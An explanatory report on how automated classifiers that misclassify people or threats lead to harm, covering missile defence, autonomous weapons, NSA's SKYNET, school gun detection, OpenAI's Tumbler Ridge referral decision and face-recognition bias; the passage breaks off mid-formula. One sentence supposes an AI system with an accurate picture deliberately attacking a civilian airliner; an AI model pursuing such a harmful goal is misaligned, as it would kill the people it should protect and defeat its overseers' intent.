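# How automated systems that misclassify people or threats cause harm, and whether such errors could lead to catastrophe

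## From a sensor reading to a harmful act

In automated classification, a program called a classifier sorts people, objects or events into classes. An air-defence computer sorts radar tracks into hostile and harmless aircraft, and a welfare agency's software sorts claimants into ordinary and suspect ones. Most classifiers have low stakes. When a spam filter errs, for example, somebody misses an email. The stakes are higher when a person or another machine responds to the classification by firing a missile, making an arrest, stopping a benefit or failing to brake.

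A misclassification does no harm until a person or machine acts on it. Several steps separate the error from a death or a ruined life, and at most of them somebody could in principle catch it. The fault may lie in a learned model, a rule that an engineer wrote, a database that nobody updated, or a person who misread a screen, and each needs a different fix. Press accounts tend to reduce all of these to "the AI got it wrong".

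### One aircraft, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a passenger aircraft leaves an airport near a front line and flies towards a missile battery. Its transponder, the device that answers electronic requests for identification, has failed.

The chain begins with a sensor reading. The battery's radar measures the aircraft's position, speed, height and heading, and registers that no reply came back. A program then turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, which stands for how closely the track resembles hostile ones. This track scores 0.74. (That need not mean that 74% of such tracks are hostile. It would mean that only if somebody had checked the scores against outcomes and adjusted them to match.)

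The system then compares the score with a threshold, above which it flags a case. Somebody has set the threshold at 0.70, so the system classes the aircraft as a "threat" and shows a red symbol on a screen. This step discards a good deal of information, because tracks scoring 0.74 and 0.99 get the same red symbol unless the designers chose to display the score as well. An officer then takes perhaps a minute to decide to launch, or the software launches according to a preset instruction.

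In a welfare office, the chain starts with a claimant's record rather than a radar reading. The system calculates a fraud score from the record and labels the claimant "suspect" if the score passes a threshold. A caseworker or a program then decides to stop the payment.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, has a term that fits the attack on the airliner. Its glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack that hits people or things that neither the commander nor the operator meant to strike. The glossary also lists causes of failure, among them human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A classifier's mistake can therefore be the only cause of a disaster or a small part of the cause.

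### Counting the errors

Following one aircraft shows how an error passes from one stage to the next, but judging a classifier requires many cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the same battery tracks 1,000 aircraft over several months and that 20 of them are threats.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as threat | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Classed as no threat | 2 | 931 | 933 |
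| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 harmless aircraft that the system flagged are false positives, or false alarms. The 2 real threats that it missed are false negatives. Three ratios describe the rest:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats: 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

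People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. In this table, the system wrongly flags only 5% of harmless aircraft, yet nearly three in four of its alarms are wrong because threats are so rare. An officer looking at a red symbol needs to know the precision, but a manufacturer's brochure may well give the false-positive rate instead.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the commander raises it from 0.70 to 0.90, the false alarms might fall from 49 to 10 while the missed threats rise from 2 to 6. No setting removes both kinds of error unless the scores separate threats from harmless aircraft perfectly. A battery that never fires has no false positives, but the Department of Defense explicitly rules this out, because its definition of minimising failure is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's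 objectives. So somebody always chooses how many false alarms to accept for each threat caught, even if only by leaving a default setting alone.

### Learned classifiers and written rules

The program that produced the score of 0.74 could have come about in two quite different ways.

The system might use fixed rules that an engineer wrote by hand. One such rule could class an aircraft as a threat if it does not answer, flies faster than a certain speed and heads for the battery. Anyone who can read the rule can see why it flagged the airliner. But the rule covers only what the engineer foresaw, and this engineer did not account for broken transponders.

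A learned classifier gets its rule from examples. Developers collect past tracks and label each with the class recorded as correct. The program starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and computes a score s for every example. A penalty measures how far the score lies from the label. One common penalty is −ln(s) for an example labelled "threat" and −ln(1 − s) for one labelled "harmless". A harmless airliner that scores 0.74 receives a penalty of 1.35, and one that scores 0.10 receives a penalty of 0.11. The training procedure calculates which small change to each adjustable number would lower the average penalty, makes those changes, and repeats many thousands of times. The developers then test the result on labelled examples that they kept out of training.

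This procedure reduces a penalty for departing from a particular set of labels, without any reference to aircraft or hostility, so it fits a wrong label as closely as a correct one. It also doesn't produce a rule that a person can read, so developers have to infer why the airliner scored 0.74 by testing the model with altered inputs.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computer aids for commanders back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees that experts built by hand, and describes a shift since then towards training on data. It argues that critics of "military AI" often fail to specify which sort of system they mean, and that an objection to one sort may not apply to another. This point applies with some force to classification errors, since retraining a model will not correct an obsolete entry in a target database.

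Classification errors have three main sources. The first is training data that are unrepresentative, incomplete or wrongly labelled. The second is reward misspecification, in which designers train or judge a classifier by a measure that differs from what they want. The third is distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of training, so the classifier encounters cases unlike any it learned from. Written rules have no training data, but they can still fail because of a badly chosen objective or changed conditions.

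### How much the machine does alone

Whether the red symbol leads to a launch depends largely on what the machine is allowed to do on its own. Most systems in use have one of four degrees of autonomy.

At the lowest degree, the system informs its users. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, and learned models pick out vehicles and structures in the data. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that the platform can alert users when conditions they have set are met. These alerts apply a written rule to a learned model's output, so an error in either could cause a false alert.

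At the next degree of autonomy, the system proposes an action and a person approves it. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, works this way in its manual mode, where it detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage. In its "auto-fire" mode, it engages the selected target independently of the operator. The same hardware, with the same classifier and error rates, can therefore operate at different degrees of autonomy depending on its setting.

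At the next level of autonomy, the human is "on the loop", meaning that the system acts and a person can stop it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The drone can carry out the whole mission while an operator supervises and can intervene. In practice, the Altius seems to have operated one level lower than advertised. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an arrangement in which the operator must make the final decision on each potential target.

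At the highest level of autonomy, the system acts alone. By the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and according to Ukrainian intelligence it can choose and attack targets beyond the reach of any radio link. Autonomy at this level does not require AI. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) notes that the standard definition includes missile interceptors and even landmines. A pressure mine is about the simplest classifier possible, with one sensor, one threshold and no way to tell a soldier from a child.

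An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action after someone activates it. The Department of Defense includes weapons that an operator can override in this category. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, which a person must approve. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two by how an error becomes harm. If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

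Decision support is not necessarily safer than autonomous weapons. The person reviewing its output is a safeguard only if he or she can and sometimes does disagree, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, makes disagreement less likely. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases (setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result) and find that autonomous weapons are confined to the attack, while decision support can be used in all four. A false entry in a target list may be weeks old by the time anyone aims at it, and those who carry out the strike may never see the score behind it. A Harpy that hunts only radar transmitters could plausibly kill fewer people by mistake than a program that nominates thousands of individuals for human approval.

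The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw. Under the American directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against such a formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, they have taken over the job of classifying targets from the operator, and it is unclear whether the operator's selection still covers what they hit.

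American policy also does not require a person to approve each strike, though officials often speak as if it did. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current systems.

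In September 2026, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal result "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that networks pose a difficulty because one sensor may find the target, another component may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next. If such a network carried out a wrongful strike, investigators would first have to establish which component made the mistake. In November, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

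### Error, misuse and hostile aims

Machines can contribute to terrible harm without misclassifying anything. A government may use accurate face recognition to find and imprison its critics, and a better classifier makes this deliberate misuse worse. An AI system might also pursue a harmful goal with an accurate picture of the world. It could attack the airliner even though it had correctly classified it as civilian, and better perception would not prevent the attack.

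Unlike the harm in these cases, harm through misclassification would not have happened if the system had put the case in the right class. The harm to the airliner with the broken transponder meets this test. So does the harm from a strike on the wrong target that an enemy provokes with decoys or false signals, even though the enemy intended it. A strike that correctly identifies a military target but kills a disproportionate number of bystanders does not meet the test. The law of war forbids such a strike for a different reason. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that deciding whether to attack involves more than identifying a target.

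Serious harm here means death, grave injury, wrongful imprisonment, or the loss of the income or home a household depends on. Catastrophe means harm on the scale of a large war or worse, with deaths in the millions. A full airliner carries a few hundred people, so a catastrophe would kill as many people as several thousand airliner crashes. To cause that many deaths, an error would have to trigger a single act of enormous force, such as a nuclear launch on a false warning, or set off retaliation that grows into a large war. Otherwise, it would have to repeat as a common-mode error, in which one fault makes many systems, or many decisions by one system, fail in the same way before anyone notices.

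## Why rare threats produce many false alarms

In the missile battery example, one aircraft in fifty was a threat, and nearly three in four alarms were wrong. Most searches for dangerous people start from a far lower base rate, since very few travellers are terrorists and very few pupils bring a gun to school. At such low rates, a classifier that rarely errs about any given person can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies whether the classifier is a learned model, a written rule or a human guard.

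### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a government screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its classifier catches 99% of the threats and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore flags 99 threats and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless people. Of these roughly 10,100 alarms, about 1% are correct, a share known as the classifier's precision.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, h the share of real threats that the system catches, and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen person is a threat and gets flagged is b × h. The chance that he or she is harmless and gets flagged is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

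precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

With b = 0.00001, h = 0.99 and f = 0.001, this comes to 0.0098.

Catching the one remaining threat would barely improve precision, because it would add one true alarm to 10,000 false ones. Precision depends much more on the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be right, that rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, which is the base rate.

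The formula also explains why a classifier can do well in a trial and badly in use. If police use the same program at a checkpoint after a tip-off, and 1 person in 100 there is a threat, about 91% of its alarms are right. If the manufacturer tests it on examples of which half are threats, 99.9% of its alarms are right. Its error rates are the same in all three settings.

The classifier can still be useful with a precision of 1%. Before the screening, each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a threat. A flagged person has a chance of about 1 in 100, which is a thousand times higher. How much harm the program does depends on what happens to the 10,000 harmless people it flags.

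### Choosing the threshold

As with the missile battery, raising the threshold would shorten the list but make the system miss more threats. The table uses invented figures for the same 10 million people.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

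As the threshold falls, each extra threat caught brings more false alarms than the one before. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 catches 30 more threats but adds 900 false alarms, or 30 per threat. Lowering it further to 0.90 adds 1,000 false alarms per extra threat, and catching the last remaining threat adds 90,000.

A better classifier can ease this trade-off. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a program that looks for images of child sexual abuse. In OpenAI's internal tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the old system, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right. Doubling the share of correct flags would raise it from 40% to 80%, but from 1% to only 2%, which would still leave reviewers with 98 harmless cases in every 100 flagged.

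Where the threshold should lie depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a particular case is a threat, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless person, and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the person is a threat, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

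p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad, one should act when a threat is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, one should act whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Following this rule means knowingly acting on some cases that are about 99.9% likely to be harmless. With this weighting, the step from 0.95 to 0.90 in the table does as much good as harm, because it adds 1,000 false alarms for each extra threat caught.

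A 0.1% probability that someone is a threat may be enough to justify a minor check. Airports X-ray every bag on much weaker grounds, and few people object because an X-ray barely inconveniences the passenger. But the same probability would be an outrageous basis for shooting somebody. The threshold should therefore depend on the action as well as the classifier, since the same score may justify a second look without justifying an arrest.

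The derivation assumes that p is a true probability, which a raw score often isn't, and that the action prevents the harm. Someone must also decide how heavily to weigh misses and false alarms, and they can get this wrong, especially if they are held responsible for misses while strangers are harmed by false alarms.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a search of this kind in Pakistan. Its slides of June 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden and published as the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a program for finding couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The program used phone metadata, meaning records of calls and locations. It covered about 55 million "selectors", which were phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

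The analysts had seven phones that they attributed to known couriers. They set one aside and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish the other six from randomly chosen phones. Then they checked how the program scored the phone they had set aside, and repeated this for each of the seven. They also took 100,000 random phones and assumed that all of them belonged to harmless people, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare.

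At the threshold where the program missed half the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the harmless phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) applied that rate to 55 million phones and calculated that 99,000 people would be wrongly flagged. The number of people would be somewhat smaller, because one person may use several SIM cards. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" to the training data, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, which still implies 4,400 false alarms.

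Precision depends on the number of couriers, which the slides do not give. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the program would find 50 of them. About one in 2,000 alarms would be correct at the higher false-positive rate, and about one in 90 at the lower rate.

The NSA's analysts ranked the phones and looked at the top of the ranking. The slides contain no evidence that they drew up a list of 99,000 suspects, which would have been a much less sensible way to use a weak classifier. After they enlarged the training data, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The analysts took this as an encouraging sign. It shows that the ranking favoured people like those the agency was already watching, but the slides report no check on whether the users of the other 479 phones had anything to do with al-Qaeda.

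According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the website Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the program on, and that a test on the training records would be worthless. The slides show that the analysts held each courier out of the training data in turn, which partly addresses his objection. The slides don't make clear whether the 100,000 harmless phones were used for both training and testing. If they were, the reported false-positive rates are probably too low, because a random forest can fit closely to the examples it was trained on.

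Ball's complaint about the small number of known couriers is harder to answer. With only seven couriers, one more hit or miss changes the measured miss rate by 14 percentage points, so a true miss rate of 20% or 80% could have produced this result. The false alarm rate of 0.008% is based on eight phones out of 100,000. Another of the agency's measures, an average of how near the top the held-out couriers ranked, got slightly worse when the analysts added training data (from 1/9.9 to 1/14). Ball later told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm but the training data and validation were inadequate, which seems fair.

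In the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He already had a number on a terrorist watch list, so officials had apparently labelled him before the program scored him. If the label was false, the error began with people and a database. The classifier only looked for phones that move like couriers' phones, and the phone of a reporter who travels to meet militants will move that way.

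Nobody outside the US government can say what a high score led to. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results. Its former director, Michael Hayden, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he wasn't describing SKYNET in particular. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program chose drone targets on its own, and more likely that it was one of several sources that analysts and commanders weighed. Without disclosure, outsiders can't know how much weight they gave it. The slides therefore don't support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people, but they don't rule out that it contributed to some wrongful deaths.

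### Gun detection in schools

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert that searches video from more than 7,000 security cameras for guns. Such a system can work only if its false-positive rate per image is extremely low. If each camera produced only one false alarm a year, the staff would still receive about 19 a day.

In October 2025 the program flagged a 16-year-old pupil, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School. He told The Banner that he had finished a packet of Doritos after football practice and put the empty packet in his pocket. Several police officers then arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the packet.

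The district did have a human check. According to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, trained safety staff review each alert immediately, then either confirm it and call the police or cancel it and take no further action. This alert came at 7:04 p.m., and staff had cancelled it by 7:06, according to district records summarised by the news aggregator Particle News. The principal still reported it at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that a district spokesperson acknowledged the principal hadn't known of the cancellation.

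Omnilert expressed regret and attributed the mistake to the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen was holding it. The company and the district said the system had worked as designed. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that county officials called for a review of how the school used the system. The district later announced that it would retrain its staff.

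The cost rule partly supports the defence. An alert that only makes a trained person look at a picture takes a few seconds of their time, while a missed gun may lead to many deaths, so the threshold should be low enough that most alerts are false. An alert that sends armed officers towards a teenager needs a much higher threshold. At Kenwood, an alert with a threshold suited to review led to a police response because the result of the review didn't reach the person who called the police. The claim that the system worked is plausible only if "the system" means just the detection software and the reviewer.

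The opposite error occurred in Nashville in January 2025, when gun-detection cameras at Antioch High School missed the weapon of a student who opened fire. A lower threshold would have helped if the gun had appeared on video and scored slightly too low. If no camera had a clear view of it, a lower threshold would only have caused more false alarms. A district buying such a system needs to know how often guns in its buildings would be visible to its cameras, as well as how well the program recognises them in pictures.

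### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured 25 other people, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, later disclosed that it had banned her account eight months before the attack over conversations about violence and had not told the police.

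In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that an automated system had detected her account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI had one standard for banning an account and a stricter one for going to the police. It decided that the conversations broke its rules but showed no "credible and imminent planning" of an attack.

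Having two thresholds makes sense in principle, since a needless ban takes away a user's account, while a needless referral may send armed police to a harmless person's home. The dispute is about whether OpenAI set the higher threshold, for referrals, correctly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports on lawsuits by people who were at the school, which allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. British Columbia has also sued. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI had cited the shooter's privacy as a reason for its decision, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect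 the public.

The cost rule can show what the disagreement depends on, once it accounts for referrals that fail to prevent an attack. If a referral succeeds with probability q, C_FN in the formula becomes q × C_FN, because some of the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose that a missed attack is 1,000 times worse than a needless referral and that police would prevent one attack in ten. Referral is then right when p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Requiring credible and imminent planning seems to demand far more certainty. Someone else might think a missed attack is only 100 times worse, perhaps because police visits to disturbed people can go badly and because users may stop confiding in a service that reports them. Their threshold would be about 9%.

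O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, because a user might pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method and a time, and that it would refer the same account if it found it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The ban had achieved little by itself, because the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

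The original decision may still have been reasonable on the evidence of June 2025. One attack is little evidence of how dangerous such accounts are in general. Estimating that would require knowing how many users wrote similar things and how many of them went on to hurt anybody. Outsiders cannot judge the individual case either without the conversations. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports the province's complaint that the company would not hand them over. The strongest reason to think that the threshold was too high is the alleged recommendation by OpenAI's own reviewers, who had read the messages.

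OpenAI stated in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company gave no breakdown of the figure, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it supplied no baseline for comparison. The total doesn't show how many referrals averted attacks and how many only frightened families. To estimate precision, OpenAI would have to publish how many referrals police found to be justified, and to estimate misses, it would have to count the attackers it flagged but didn't report.

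### When a second test helps

Defenders of mass screening have a good response to the problem of false alarms, which is that nobody needs to act on the first one. The classifier can narrow 10 million people down to 10,100, and the government can then afford to give that smaller group a second test that would be far too expensive to give everyone.

Suppose the second test also catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless people. It would leave 98 of the 99 threats and 10 of the 10,000 harmless people on the list, raising precision from 1% to about 91%. Even a mediocre second test that catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless people would raise precision to 16%.

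This calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If half of the 10,000 false alarms instead come from people whose circumstances mislead both tests, such as reporters who travel like couriers, about 5,000 harmless people will pass the excellent second test, and precision will be only 2%. A second program trained on the same phone records would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, while an informant who knew the suspect would add new information.

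The second test must also keep the real threats. If the claims in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are true, OpenAI's automated system and its reviewers both flagged a real danger, but OpenAI dismissed it at the final stage under a stricter criterion. Requiring an alarm to pass several checks reduces false positives but causes more real threats to be missed, so it suits cases where acting would do more harm than delaying.

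The second test should also be quick. The reviewers in Baltimore County needed about two minutes, which may be too long when a gunman is already in the building. Two minutes is also a large part of the time available after a warning of missile attack. The reviewers' answer then has to reach whoever is about to act. The test should also do little harm itself. An armed search established that a schoolboy had no gun, but it was a terrible way to check. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every true one may stop looking carefully, which would weaken the check where the base rate makes it most necessary.

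A second test also cannot catch threats that the first one missed, because it only checks cases the first one flagged. At Antioch High School, the gun triggered no alert, so reviewers had nothing to check.

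## Errors learned from training data and labels

A learned classifier's error rates depend largely on its training examples. Faulty examples can cause it to misclassify one group of people at a high rate, or to learn the wrong criteria for identifying threats, even while its average results still look good.

### Too few examples of some groups

Training lowers the average penalty over all examples, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the result. Suppose 95% of the training faces are white and 5% are Black, and a small adjustment to the model would lower the penalty by 0.01 for white faces but raise it by 0.10 for Black faces. The average would change by 0.95 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.10, or −0.0045. Training would make this adjustment because the average penalty, the only measure it uses, would fall.

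Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the training photographs include few Black women, training does little to make the model distinguish one Black woman from another. The model then gives different women similar lists, and a search for one of them may return a photograph of someone else.

In 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs. Most performed differently for different demographic groups. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often 10 to 100 times as many. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces. Those developers presumably trained on more Asian faces,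 which fits the explanation that the gap comes from training data, but the study did not investigate causes.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, read the same data more favourably, noting that only four of 116 algorithms tested on American mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Both groups' rates can be tiny even when one is many times the other. But a 1% rate, if it applied to each comparison of two photographs, would produce 190,000 false matches in a police search of 19 million photographs.

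British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, using software from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs. In some searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In the rest it did not, so any candidate that scored above the threshold was a false positive.

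| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had the highest false-positive rate, 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The exact ratios are uncertain because the 0.04% rate for white volunteers has a standard error as large as itself, but the gap between white volunteers and the others is much too large to be chance. Rates in daily use may differ because the test database held equal numbers of each group, unlike a real police database. The laboratory did not examine how Cognitec had trained the software, so the most likely explanation, too few Black and Asian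 faces in the training data, is unconfirmed.

A false positive here harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the surveillance picture, usually someone of the same ethnic group, by making them a possible suspect.

The table also suggests an easy remedy, which is to raise the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that their national council then raised the threshold. This cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council soon lowered the threshold again.

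That drop is far larger than the laboratory's figures would predict if the lost matches had been correct, since the software still found nearly 92% of the volunteers at a threshold of 0.90. Most of the lost candidates may have been false. Or grainy pictures from shop cameras may score lower than the laboratory's good photographs, in which case the police did lose many correct matches. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a count of how many candidates turned out to be correct. The Home Office would not tell the two reporters which threshold the police now use, but it claims that the software finds over 99% of people in the database. In the laboratory, the software reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

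Newer software has largely removed this trade-off, at least on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the intended replacement on the same volunteers in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Over a wide range of thresholds, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches and produced no false positives for any group. When the testers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave false positives, they found no significant difference between ethnic groups, though younger people still fared worse than older ones. The government plans to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

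Face recognition can also be accurate on the street. In London in 2024–25, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from live face-recognition cameras were correct, according to POST, the British Parliament's science office. The false-positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned over 3 million faces. At a rate that low, 99.5% of alerts can be correct even though few passers-by are wanted. So developers can greatly reduce unequal error rates through better data, better models or both. This is easier for face matching because whether two photographs show the same person is a fact that can be checked.

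### Labels that record a guess

The label "combatant" in a military database records an analyst's judgment about a man, perhaps based on whom he met or where he slept. There is no plain answer to check that judgment against, but the training procedure uses it as if it were a fact.

The American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen show how loosely people can be classified as threats. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* explains that in "signature strikes" the United States killed people based on their patterns of behaviour, without confirming who they were. Action on Armed Violence's *Military age males in US drone strikes* calls this a judgement about what somebody will do in future, when he may not have fought anyone yet. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, described the definition of a target as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40".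 He added that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting", according to Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. In 2013 Ben Emmerson, a United Nations investigator, welcomed new American rules on drone strikes, saying they disposed of the "myth" that the United States could regard all such men as combatants (Common Dreams, 2013). The two claims are compatible, because Emmerson was talking about whom the rules allowed the United States to attack, and the newspaper was describing how officials classified the dead.

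An unnamed former military official claimed that the CIA had killed most of the people on its target list without knowing they were there. If so, these patterns did pick out some senior militants, but the claim doesn't show how many other people fitted the same patterns.

Signature strikes did not need a learned classifier, since analysts could choose the patterns themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that a model later trained on records of those strikes could repeat their mistakes. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that skewed data could lead a system to class all civilian men as combatants. The Responsible Statecraft article asserts that targeting systems already make this error, but it names no system that developers trained on these records. It is also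 unclear whether the labels used to train Lavender, Israel's program for nominating people as targets in Gaza, confuse civilians with combatants.

Suppose developers have records of 10,000 men, of whom analysts labelled 1,000 "combatant". Of those 1,000, 800 were combatants and 200 were civilians. The analysts correctly labelled the other 9,000 men "civilian".

Suppose one program reproduces the analysts' labels exactly. In a test against those labels it would make no mistakes, although one in five of the men it flags is a civilian. A second program classifies everyone correctly and flags only the 800 real combatants, but the same test would count it as missing 200 of 1,000 combatants. Developers who trust the test will choose the first program.

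How much damage the wrong labels do in training depends on whether they follow a pattern. If a share r of a recognisable group of men has the label "combatant", and the model gives them all a score s, their average penalty is

−r × ln(s) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − s)

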